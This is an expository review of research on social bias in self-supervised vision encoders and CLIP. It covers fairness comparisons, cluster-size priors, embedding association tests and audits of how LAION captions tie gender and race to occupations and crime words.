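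If a bias also appears without negatives, negatives can't be its only cause. SimSiam, which uses no negatives, showed group merging much as SimCLR did, and its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was similar.

Some researchers think self-supervised training should do less harm than supervised training, because annotators' prejudices can't enter through labels and because it learns a wider range of features. Others have found that it has its own biases, including one toward features that divide the data into groups of equal size.

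### Rare classes, with and without labels

Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, used two sets of 116,000 ImageNet photos, each covering 1,000 classes. One set had the same number of photos in every class, while in the other the rarest class had 5 photos and the most common had about 250 times as many. They trained the same kind of network on each set separately with labels, with SimSiam and with MoCo v2, a revised MoCo. They then tested the networks on ImageNet with a linear probe trained on balanced data, and also fine-tuned them (continued training all the weights) on photos of birds, cars, aircraft and pets.

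| Pretraining | ImageNet: balanced | ImageNet: imbalanced | Other photos: balanced | Other photos: imbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 54.3% | 52.9% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| MoCo v2 | 50.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% | 80.2% |
| SimSiam | – | – | 80.7% | 80.6% |

The differences are small but consistent. Across five dataset sizes, imbalance lowered MoCo v2's ImageNet results by 0.3 to 1.4 points and the supervised network's by 1.4 to 3.2. On the other photos, the supervised network lost 1.1 to 1.6 points, while both self-supervised methods stayed within half a point of their results with balanced data.

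Imbalanced training reduced MoCo v2's accuracy less than the supervised network's, but at the largest size the supervised network still did better on ImageNet after such training. The figures are averages over all classes, which can hide large losses on rare ones.

Liu and colleagues explain the result with a simplified model that has two unrelated features, $e_1$ and $e_2$. An image from one of two common classes is

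$$x=\pm e_1-q\,c\,e_2+\text{noise}$$

where the sign of $e_1$ gives the class, $c$ is a fixed strength and $q$ is 0 or 1 at random. An image from the rare class is $e_2$ plus noise. Labels reward the network for learning $e_1$ from the common classes, and the rare images are too few to teach it $e_2$. Self-supervised training learns both features, because both vary strongly among the common images, and a probe can then use $e_2$ to recognise the rare class. The self-supervised loss in this proof has no negatives, so the advantage comes from training without labels and not from contrasting images.

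An experiment with SimCLR followed the same design. In the common classes, the left half of each image showed the labelled object and the right half came from a random photo. In the rare classes, which had ten images each, only the right half showed anything. A probe on the rare classes reached 70.1% with SimCLR and 44.3% with the supervised network. The researchers built these images so that the common classes contained features useful for recognizing the rare ones, which may not be true of real data.

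This advantage could be a drawback when the feature is a sensitive attribute. In photos labelled by type of clothing, for example, gender could correspond to $e_2$. Supervised training encourages a network to learn gender only if it helps predict the label, whereas a self-supervised network may learn it anyway.

### Faces, with the same training images

In *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) trained networks called SEER on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram images. They used SwAV, which assigns the views of a photo to clusters instead of comparing pairs of photos. To test the embeddings, they took 2,982 video frames of people who had stated their own gender and searched for the closest match to each among 24,108 other faces. The table gives the share of searches that returned a face of the same gender.

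| Training method | Training images | Women | Men | Darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | ImageNet | 67.5% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| SwAV | ImageNet | 62.1% | 93.0% | 50.3% |
| SwAV (SEER, same architecture) | Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 78.2% |
| SwAV (SEER, 10 billion parameters) | Instagram | 93.9% | 95.8% | 90.3% |

When trained on ImageNet, SwAV had a larger gap between men and women (31 points) than the supervised network (24). Training SwAV on Instagram images instead reduced its gap to 9 points. The paper's title credits both uncurated images and the absence of supervision, but these results support only the first. Testing the second would require a supervised network trained on the Instagram images.

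A small gap on this test means that the embeddings capture gender about equally well for women and men. SEER therefore counts as fairer partly because it encodes women's gender more reliably, which is weak evidence about the concepts it associates with women.

A second test of the same two ImageNet networks gave the opposite result. After fine-tuning both on labelled photos, Goyal and colleagues counted how often each gave a person a non-human label, such as "ape" or "swine", with at least 10% confidence. Across four groups defined by gender and skin tone, the supervised network did so for 1.8% to 6.0% of photos and SwAV for 0.1% to 0.3%. SwAV also gave the labels "face" or "people" more often in every group, so lower confidence alone doesn't explain the difference.

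### Health data and fine-tuning

*Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues, 2024) compared supervised training with a version of SimCLR on hospital and sensor data, using a similar small network for both. It measured how far ratios between groups, such as the ratio of their rates of positive predictions, departed from 1. Self-supervised pretraining reduced the average departure from 0.24 to 0.21 for predicting deaths in hospital and from 0.23 to 0.17 for detecting depression. It made no significant difference for telling sleep from waking.

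The depression result is hard to interpret because neither model did much better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.53 with supervised training and 0.52 with self-supervised pretraining. For users with disabilities, the supervised model scored 0.61 and the self-supervised one 0.32, although both estimates are very uncertain. In the hospital data, the AUC for Black patients was below the overall AUC by about the same amount with supervised training (0.08) as with self-supervised pretraining (0.07).

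Yfantidou and colleagues also found that fairness depended on how many layers they retrained with labels. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, studied the effect of that number on face photos. They pretrained SimCLR on 162,770 CelebA photos and predicted 40 attributes, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick". For each attribute, they split the test photos into two groups by every other attribute in turn and recorded the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, for the group on which the model did worse.

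| Training after SimCLR | Median worst-subgroup F1 |
|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 0.43 |
| Only batch-normalisation statistics updated | 0.69 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 0.72 |
| No SimCLR, supervised from the start | 0.71 |

Batch-normalisation layers rescale a network's internal signals using running averages from training. Updating these averages removed most of the deficit without changing the weights that SimCLR had learned, possibly because the original averages came from cropped and recoloured views, which differ from ordinary photos. The frozen encoder's low score is also weak evidence of unfairness, because the encoder did poorly on both sides of most splits and the median difference between subgroups was only about 0.04.

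Hong's *Precautionary Unfairness in Self-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training* is less optimistic than Ramapuram and colleagues. It reports that fairness-aware fine-tuning doesn't easily correct the effects of imbalanced groups in pretraining. The amount of labelled data may explain the difference. Ramapuram and colleagues used labels for the whole training set, whereas Hong's experiments include a version of CelebA with only 1% of the data labelled.

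Adding labels to the contrastive loss doesn't remove the problem either. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) traces unfairness in supervised contrastive learning both to sensitive information that helps to separate negatives and to unequal group sizes.

### A preference for groups of equal size

K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, divides data points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point is close to the centre of its cluster. It works best when the clusters are similar in size. *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* (Assran, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) shows that the self-supervised losses of SwAV, MSN and VICReg are variants of k-means, and that SimCLR's is too under further assumptions. These losses therefore favour features that divide the data evenly.

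The preference is easiest to see in MSN, which matches a partly hidden view of a photo with another view and has no negatives. Its loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n^+,p_n)-\lambda H(\bar p)$$

Here $p_n$ and $p_n^+$ are the network's probabilities of assigning the two views of photo $n$ to each cluster. The first term is small when the network confidently assigns both views to the same cluster. In the second term, $\bar p$ is the average assignment over the batch, $H(\bar p)$ is its entropy and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The loss subtracts this entropy, so it is lower when the clusters are closer to equal in size.

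The average reward for encoding an attribute under InfoNCE is also an entropy. So with or without negatives, the average reward is larger for an attribute that splits the data in half, as gender often does, than for one that marks out a small group.

Assran and colleagues demonstrated the effect by placing a digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photos, with some digits more common than others. By default, MSN's loss favours clusters of equal size, which led the encoder to discard the digit. When they changed the loss to favour cluster sizes that matched the digits' actual distribution, images with the same digit became neighbours. But the right setting depends on the data. Favouring unequal clusters improved results after pretraining on an imbalanced set of plant and animal images, but greatly reduced accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet, whose classes are fairly balanced.

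In another experiment, they used five methods to train models on ImageNet, with batches that contained images from either 960 classes or only a few (8 for SimCLR, 2 for MSN and VICReg). Every image was equally likely to appear under both schemes.

| Method | How the loss uses the rest of the batch | Change in ImageNet accuracy with few classes per batch (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | As negatives | −11.2 |
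| MSN | To keep clusters equally full | −17.7 |
| VICReg | To keep embeddings varied | −17.7 |
| data2vec | Not at all | −0.8 |
| MAE | Not at all | −0.1 |

False negatives could explain why SimCLR lost accuracy, since about an eighth of its negatives shared the anchor's class, but not why MSN and VICReg did, since they have no negatives. All three affected methods have a term that spreads out the embeddings of a batch. The experiment doesn't show how much a rare group of people would lose, because the batches were far more extreme than ordinary sampling would produce and the classes were objects.

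### Social associations without negatives

An embedding association test measures whether one group's embeddings lie closer to a set of concepts than another group's do. Let $X$ and $Y$ be photos of two groups, such as men and women, and let $A$ and $B$ be photos that represent two concepts, such as career and family. For a photo $w$,

$$s(w)=\underset{a\in A}{\text{mean}}\ \mathrm{sim}(w,a)-\underset{b\in B}{\text{mean}}\ \mathrm{sim}(w,b)$$

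The effect size is the average of $s$ over $X$ minus its average over $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all photos in both groups. A positive value indicates an association of men with career and women with family. Researchers shuffle the photos between the groups many times to test whether the difference could be due to chance.

Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, ran 39 such tests on networks with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet. At a significance threshold of 0.01, contrastive methods showed 8 to 12 associations. A clustering method called ODC showed 2, and a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated showed none. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because ODC was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than NPID, one of the contrastive methods.

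Negatives don't fully explain it either. Sirotkin and colleagues count BYOL as contrastive although it uses no negatives, and a network trained to predict the relative position of two patches also showed many associations. Counting significant results can be misleading too. They found many associations in an untrained network with random weights, and 11 of the 13 they examined persisted after they shuffled the pixels of the target images, so those 11 must have come from the overall brightness and colour of the test photos.

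Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, compared methods that match views with methods that reconstruct or predict image content. The view-matching methods showed fewer significant associations on average. Sirotkin and colleagues compared contrastive methods with different alternatives, so the two findings don't contradict each other. The ranking of methods by effect size also depends on which association is measured.

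| Method | Type | Men with career, women with family | Light skin with pleasant, dark skin with unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | Two views, with negatives | 1.41 | −0.11 |
| DINO | Two views, no negatives | 0.38 | −0.13 |
| MSN | Two views, no negatives | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| BEiT | Masked image | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| MAE | Masked image | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| iGPT | Predicts pixels in sequence | 0.22 | 1.31 |

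All six models link women with family, so this association doesn't require negatives, but it is strongest in MoCo, the only one trained with them. MoCo was trained on a smaller version of ImageNet than the others, so the comparison is uneven. Brinkmann and colleagues also trained MoCo and MAE from scratch on the same images with the same architecture, and the effect size was 1.25 for MoCo and 0.50 for MAE. This is the best evidence here that a contrastive method can strengthen a gender association. The cause could be the negatives, the paired views or MoCo's better recognition of what the photos show.

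For skin tone, by contrast, the three methods that reconstruct or predict image content link light skin with pleasant images, and the three view-matching methods do not. Colour distortion may explain this, since brightness is less useful for matching recoloured views.

### Which comparisons are like for like

*DINOv3* (2025) uses Goyal and colleagues' test of recognising household objects around the world and reports a 23% drop in performance from the highest-income to the lowest-income homes. The relative difference between Europe and Africa was just over 14%, compared with more than 17% for its predecessor, DINOv2, and 23% for the largest SEER network. None of these encoders uses InfoNCE, so regional gaps don't depend on its negatives. But the encoders differ in training data and size as well as in method, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

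The training data may matter more than any of these choices. SEER's large improvement on faces coincided with a change of training images. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) found that the dataset was the strongest predictor of bias across 131 CLIP models. The next table shows which comparisons keep the images and architecture fixed.

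| Comparison | Same images | Same architecture | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu: labels, MoCo v2 and SimSiam | Yes | Yes | Object classes only |
| Goyal: labels and SwAV on ImageNet | Yes | Yes | The two tests disagree |
| Goyal: labels on ImageNet and SEER | No | Only for the smaller SEER | No supervised network trained on Instagram |
| Yfantidou: labels and SimCLR | Yes | Nearly | Health data, not images |
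| Ramapuram: labels and SimCLR | Yes | Yes | Results depend on fine-tuning |
| Assran: many or few classes per batch | Yes | Yes, within each method | Object classes and extreme batches |
| Sirotkin: self-supervised methods | Yes | Yes | Training ran for 70 to 440 passes through the data |
| Brinkmann: six published encoders | No | No | MoCo used a smaller dataset |
| Brinkmann: MoCo and MAE from scratch | Yes | Yes | Only one association tested |
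| DINOv3 and DINOv2 | No | No | Several changes at once |

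## How web captions tie people's appearance to words

In image-text training, a dataset's captions can bias a model. A person's appearance can help the model predict words that don't describe appearance, such as job titles.

### Matching "nurse" without a word about gender

Suppose every caption in a dataset contains either "nurse" or "engineer", equally often, and none mentions gender. Women make up 90% of the people shown with "nurse" and 10% of those shown with "engineer". Before looking at the photo, the uncertainty about which word the caption contains is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the encoder sees the person's gender and nothing else, the remaining uncertainty is

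$$-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$$

The gender cue therefore carries 0.37 nats of information about the caption, just over half of the 0.69 nats it would carry if every caption stated the person's gender.

"Nurse" is 1.8 times as likely beside a photo of a woman as it is overall, and 0.2 times as likely beside a photo of a man. An encoder that learned the ideal similarity scores would therefore score "nurse" higher for the woman's photo than for the man's by the natural logarithm of 1.8/0.2, which is about 2.2. At CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, a difference of 0.022 in cosine similarity would be enough to represent this ninefold difference in probability.

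Gender adds less information about a person's occupation when the photo contains better clues. If scrubs or a hard hat revealed the occupation in half the photos, gender would add nothing in those photos, and the average information it adds would fall to 0.18 nats. Gender is most useful in plain portraits, where little else indicates the person's job.

Real captions are less lopsided than this example, at least when they contain pronouns. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, counted pronouns in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, the pronoun was female in 69% of those containing "nurse", 72% for "maid", 33% for "farmer" and 26% for "CEO". If "nurse" and "CEO" were equally common, these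 percentages imply that gender would provide about 0.10 nats of information, roughly a quarter as much as in the example.

Pronoun counts probably understate the effect, because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied captions for 62 occupations in a larger LAION dataset and used CLIP to classify the gender of the person in each image. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions indicated gender, and 10% of those whose captions did not. The example's figure for engineers is therefore realistic for captions that leave gender out. Those captions also give the encoder no word like "female" to match to the person's gender, so it is more likely to match the occupation to gender instead.

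### One caption for everyone in the picture

Most captions in LAION-400M are alt text, the description that a web page stores with an image so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind users. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) point out in *Multimodal datasets* that much of this text is uninformative or stereotyped, and that some consists of file names. The makers of LAION-400M kept an image-text pair only if an existing CLIP model gave it a similarity score of at least 0.3, so the CLIP model's associations may have influenced which pairs they kept.

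CLIP's loss compares one embedding of the whole image with one embedding of the whole caption, with no information about which person a word refers to. If a news photo shows a lawyer and a client leaving court and the caption mentions fraud, training links the word to the appearance of both people and to the courthouse steps.

Such accidental links would weaken with enough photos if the bystanders were a random mix of people, but men and women usually appear in separate pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) found in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* that only 17% of the images in which they labelled people show both men and women. When a picture shows only men, every word in its caption is paired with men, even if the word describes something else.

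### Early audits of LAION's text

The first audits of LAION mostly searched its text, because nobody had labelled the people in the images. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe searched for captions containing certain words for women or ethnic groups, then checked whether the caption or web address also contained one of seven terms they associated with explicit content. They found a match for 34.1% of the 34,516 captions containing "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), 28.2% of those containing "Latina" and 16.4% of those containing "Nun". The seven terms included "hot" and "adult", so some matches probably had nothing to do with explicit content.

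They also found ordinary photos with sexual or offensive text attached. Such pairs could be especially harmful in contrastive training, because when nothing in the photo corresponds to the offensive words, the person's appearance is one of the few things the model can match them with.

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran a hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from a version with two billion image-caption pairs in *Into the LAION's Den*. The detector flagged up to 0.6% of captions from the smaller dataset as hateful and up to 0.7% from the larger one. The audit covered only text, so it could not establish which groups of people appeared in the accompanying images.

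### Labelling 200 million people

To fill that gap, Girrbach and colleagues used a copy of LAION-400M. It contained 376 million pairs, about 91% of the original, because some images had disappeared from the web. An object detector found 277 million people in the images. The researchers discarded bounding boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, in which gender is hard to make out, leaving 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

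To label perceived gender, they gave three million boxes to three AI models that can answer questions about images. They selected 100,000 boxes to which all three models gave the same label (or, for the least common label, sometimes only two of the three) and used them to fine-tune a SigLIP classifier to label boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. They then used this classifier to label the whole dataset. On held-out boxes, it matched the agreed labels 97.2% of the time.

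A second classifier labelled perceived race or ethnicity in seven categories, plus "unclear". To find candidate training examples, the researchers searched the captions for country names and other terms associated with each category. They kept a person only if all three AI models chose the category associated with the terms in the caption. This left 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The finished classifier labelled about 87% of held-out examples correctly.

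By these labels, 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show people perceived as White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, people perceived as Black. The classifier marked race as unclear in more than half of the boxes.

The words that appear beside men and women are a more likely source of bias in CLIP models than the surplus of men. Girrbach and colleagues say the surplus explains why these models treat men as the default gender, but this is doubtful as stated, because CLIP's ideal similarity score cancels out how common a word or a kind of image is.

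The researchers collected captions containing any of 63 words related to crime and compared the people in those images with the people in the whole dataset. They left out images in which the group was mixed or unclear. The first column of the table gives their result. The other columns convert it into the ratio of the two shares and the logarithm of that ratio.

| Perceived group | Change in share beside crime words | Ratio | Logarithm |
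|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |
| East Asian | −22% | 0.78 | −0.25 |

By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more often a crime word appears beside that group than beside people in general. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, which CLIP's loss trains the encoder to reproduce. In these counts, crime words are almost four times as common beside people perceived as Middle Eastern as beside people perceived as White. An ideal encoder with no other information would therefore score a crime caption 1.37 higher for a face perceived as Middle Eastern than for one perceived as White.

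The counts do not show that the captions call these people criminals, because the 63 words include "arrest", "suspect", "prosecution" and "hacker", which could equally accompany a photo of a police officer, a victim or a lawyer. Another of the words, "battery", might refer to a phone. Counting everyone in the picture is still appropriate for predicting what CLIP learns, because CLIP's loss does not distinguish between the suspect and the officer either.

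The overall tone of the captions followed a similar pattern. A standard word-based sentiment score rated 33% of the non-neutral captions of images of men as negative and 21% of those of women. The share was highest, at 40%, for people perceived as Middle Eastern. The hate speech detector used in the 2023 audit instead gave higher scores to captions of women, partly because its makers trained it to find hatred of women and immigrants. Many of the high-scoring captions were sexual.

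The researchers also had an AI model describe each person and their surroundings, and looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, cricket for South Asian men, and pregnancy and flowers for White women. CLIP was not trained on these descriptions, but they suggest that the images' settings, and not only the words, differ between groups. A few topics seem implausible, such as volcanic eruptions for Black women, which the researchers could not explain.

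None of these labels cover age. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), a more recent audit, covers age and emotion as well as gender and race.

### Predicting CLIP's gender bias from its captions

Girrbach and colleagues had gender labels for the whole dataset, so they could test whether the words that appear beside women in the data are the words that CLIP associates with women. They used 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", each appearing at least 100 times in the captions.

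For each category $c$, they took the captions containing the word and kept those whose images show only women or only men. If $N_F(c)$ and $N_M(c)$ are the numbers of such images, the data bias is the share that show women:

$$b(c)=\frac{N_F(c)}{N_F(c)+N_M(c)}$$

To measure the model's bias, they used the effect size from embedding association tests, with CLIP's embedding of the word in place of the photos that represent concepts. For a set $F$ of images of women and a set $M$ of images of men, it is

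$$d(c)=\frac{\underset{x\in F}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(x,c)-\underset{y\in M}{\text{mean}}\,\cos(y,c)}{\underset{w\in F\cup M}{\text{std}}\,\cos(w,c)}$$

A positive value means that the word is closer to the images of women.

The researchers then fitted a straight line that predicts $d(c)$ from $b(c)$. The line accounted for 71% of the variation in model bias between categories ($R^2 = 0.71$) when the test images came from LAION-400M, and for 57% and 64% with two other sets of images, one of artificial faces. The corresponding correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models.

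The line fits broad social roles much better than narrower groups of words. Nearly all of 59 crime words leaned towards men in both the data and the model, but the data only weakly predicted which leaned furthest in the model. The same was true of 42 personality traits. The fit was also weaker for So-B-IT, a list of words about social bias that Hamidieh and colleagues compiled. Girrbach and colleagues suggest this is because the list includes many adjectives that captions often apply to things other than people.

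Stable Diffusion gave a similar result. The researchers generated 100 pictures of a single person for each category and counted the women. The gender balance in LAION-400M predicted the balance in the pictures with an $R^2$ of 0.64 for one version of Stable Diffusion and 0.63 for another.

### Do the captions cause the bias?

A correlation across 2,261 words is strong evidence that the model and the data share the same pattern, but weaker evidence that these particular captions produced it. Captions across the web reflect many of the same stereotypes, so a model trained on another large web collection might show almost as strong a correlation. For example, Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger dataset, and LAION-400M still predicted its bias. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix of people in CC12M, a separate web dataset of 12 million image-caption pairs.

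Showing that the captions matter requires changing the data and retraining the model. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did this with CLIP and found that its association between gender and occupation rose or fell gradually with the share of training that used rebalanced data. This supports a causal reading of the correlation in LAION-400M, although they used a different dataset.

Other research has linked co-occurrence to CLIP's behaviour. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) found that, on a set of photos with equal numbers of men and women, the gap in CLIP's accuracy between the two genders followed how strongly each was associated with the surroundings. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) studied concepts in general and found that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M were more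 accurate on pairs that the dataset's captions often mention together. It also found that LLaVA, an assistant that uses CLIP's image encoder, tended to answer "yes" to questions about such pairs whether or not that was correct.

The labels are another possible weakness because the classifier that measured gender in the data was built from SigLIP, which is contrastively pretrained like CLIP. If both models tend to misclassify half-hidden figures beside cars as men, "mechanic" will be associated with men in both the data and the model, and part of the correlation will come from this shared error. Using three AI models to choose the training labels reduces this risk only partly, since one of them was a version of LLaVA, which also uses a contrastively pretrained image encoder.

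The error is probably small for gender. Two people checked 648 images and disagreed with the classifier only about people they considered unclear or mixed. In some of those cases, the person was mostly hidden and the classifier had relied on clothing. The highest $R^2$, 0.71, still deserves some caution because its test images came from the gender classifier's training set, and AI models had picked those images for their clear gender cues.

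The race labels are much less certain. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance level), was 0.65 between the two annotators and 0.64 between the annotators and the classifier. The classifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but this agreement was only moderate, and the annotators often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern.

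The race classifier's training could also have inflated the crime figures. Its "Middle Eastern" training examples were people whose captions mentioned countries such as Iraq and Syria. If many of those photos came from war reporting, the classifier may have learned to treat uniforms or rubble as signs of ethnicity, and would then label more people "Middle Eastern" when their captions contained words about violence. This effect is unlikely to explain all of the +206% figure, because the figure is so large, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

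Girrbach and colleagues could not establish whether racial associations in the data predict those in the model, because too few of the social categories appeared often enough with people who are not White. The crime figures therefore show only a skew in the data. That CLIP learns this skew is still an inference from the loss and from the results on gender.

### What the line leaves unexplained

The linear fit leaves between 29% and 43% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias unexplained. Some of this is probably noise. A word that appears only 100 times may have only a few dozen usable images, too few to estimate its gender balance precisely. Words with several meanings add more error.

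Girrbach and colleagues also point to indirect co-occurrence, where a caption word can become associated with men because it often appears with another word that already is. For example, "carburettor" might rarely appear beside a person but could appear in the same captions as "mechanic". The measure $b(c)$ does not capture these indirect associations, which the researchers leave to future work.

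The relationship may also be curved. Let $\pi$ be the share of women among all the single-gender images. At the optimum of CLIP's loss, the difference between a word's score for a woman and for a man, with no other clues, would be

$$\ln\frac{b(c)}{1-b(c)}-\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

This curve is steepest at the extremes. Going from 10% women to 1% changes its value by 2.4, slightly more than going from 50% to 10% does. Girrbach and colleagues found that the most male-dominated categories had more model bias than a straight line predicts. But when they fitted a cubic curve, $R^2$ rose by only one to three percentage points, so a curve of this kind can explain little of the remaining variation.

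The formula also implies that an ideal encoder would place words that appear equally often with women and men slightly closer to women, because women are the smaller group in the data. In the CLIP models, these words tended to be closer to men. Direct co-occurrence therefore doesn't explain the male default. $R^2$ doesn't reflect this, because shifting every word towards men by the same amount would leave it unchanged. The cause could be indirect associations, imperfect training, or test images of men that resemble more of the text.

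Finally, a model may amplify the bias in its data. Seshadri and colleagues tested this for Stable Diffusion by comparing each occupation's gender balance in the training images and in generated ones. Among occupations that leaned toward the same gender in both, the generated images were on average 12.6 percentage points further from an even split than the training images. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training images and 10% in the generated ones.

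Most of this apparent amplification came from comparing prompts that did not mention gender with training captions, more than half of which did.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.7 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.8 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 |

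For engineers, the amplification disappeared once the researchers excluded captions that state gender, because women made up 10% of the remaining training images too. When they used the training captions as prompts, average amplification was minimal.

The same mismatch may affect the CLIP results. Girrbach and colleagues' measure of data bias includes captions that state gender, such as "female mechanic", which make an occupation look more balanced than it is in captions that leave gender out. Repeating their fit without those captions would show how much of the unexplained variation comes from the mismatch.

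## Which features are found entangled with gender, race and age

A feature is entangled with a sensitive attribute if the presence of one raises an encoder's score for the other. Caption statistics largely predict which social roles CLIP links with women. Researchers have also looked for links between sensitive attributes and many other features, including weapons, nationality and apparent trustworthiness. Some of these links appear in nearly every model they test, while others disappear or reverse when the test photos, the available labels or the language change.

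### How researchers measure entanglement

A linear probe can show whether embeddings reveal an attribute, but its raw accuracy can mislead if the groups differ in size. On a set with 80% men, a probe that always predicts "man" is right 80% of the time. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) corrects for this by adjusting the probe's output for each group's share of the training data. The chance level is then 1/2 with two groups and 1/4 with four.

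A successful probe doesn't show which visible feature, such as a face or a necktie, revealed the attribute. It also doesn't show that a later program uses the attribute. If a linear probe fails, a more complex classifier might still succeed. Probes also need labelled photos. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) avoids this need by averaging the text embeddings of five synonyms for each concept and looking for the result inside the image encoder, but that method depends on what CLIP's text encoder associates with those words.

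Embedding association tests measure links between groups and concepts. The effect size $d$ is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. Suppose two photos of men score 0.06 and 0.02, which puts them slightly closer to career photos than to family photos, and two photos of women score −0.01 and −0.03. The averages are 0.04 and −0.02, and the standard deviation of all four scores is 0.039, so $d$ is about 1.5. That is large, since $d$ can't exceed 2 when the groups are the same size, but with only four photos it could still be due to chance. There are six ways to label two of the photos "men" and the other two "women". The real labels give the largest difference of the six, and random labels would do the same one time in six.

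The effect size $d$ also measures consistency more than magnitude. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would be the same, so the test can't show how much a search result would change.

Zero-shot labelling comes closer to how people use these models. Researchers give the model a set of labels and count how often it assigns a given label to each group. The result depends on which other labels are offered, because the labels compete. Retrieval tests compare a group's share of the top search results with its share of the collection. For example, if women appear in half the photos in a collection but in only 12 of the first 50 results for "executive", their share falls from 50% to 24%. That drop could accurately reflect the photos if fewer of the women are in offices. VisoGender, a benchmark that Girrbach and colleagues describe, reduces this problem by using photos of people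 in professional roles, balanced by perceived gender.

### What SimCLR associates without captions

In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) adapted to images the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts. They applied the adapted test to SimCLRv2, a successor to SimCLR, and to iGPT, which predicts pixels in sequence. Both models were trained without labels on ImageNet's 1.2 million photos.

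The test photos came from the original psychological tests, from the CIFAR-100 dataset or from Google Image Search. The gender and career test used 40 photos each of men and women and 21 each for career and family. The researchers chose family photos with equal numbers of men and women so that the people in them would not bias the result.

The table shows most of their 15 tests. A positive number means the association runs in the stated direction, and an asterisk marks results with $p<0.1$, the researchers' threshold for significance.

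| Association tested | Photos per group | SimCLR | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 35 | 1.69* | 0.34* |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.74* | 0.62* |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | −0.10 | 0.44* |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 1.38* | 0.86* |
| Arab-Muslim people with unpleasant, others with pleasant | 10 | 1.06* | 0.86* |
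| Light skin with pleasant, dark skin with unpleasant | 7 | −0.19 | 1.26* |
| European Americans with pleasant, African Americans with unpleasant | 6 | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| Thin people with pleasant, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | −0.30 | 1.67* |
| Young people with pleasant, old people with unpleasant | 6 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| European Americans with American, Asian Americans with foreign | 6 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
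| European Americans with the U.S., Native Americans with the world | 8 | −0.19 | −0.33 |

SimCLR showed 5 of the 15 associations and iGPT showed 8. At this threshold, chance alone would produce one or two per model. Neither model showed a significant association for disability, religion or sexuality.

Steed and Caliskan attribute most of the null results to small samples, which is plausible for tests with four to ten photos per group. Small samples can't explain SimCLR's near-zero result on the science test, which used 40 photos per group. The skin-tone result is consistent with Brinkmann and colleagues' later finding that encoders trained on recoloured views did not link light skin with pleasant images.

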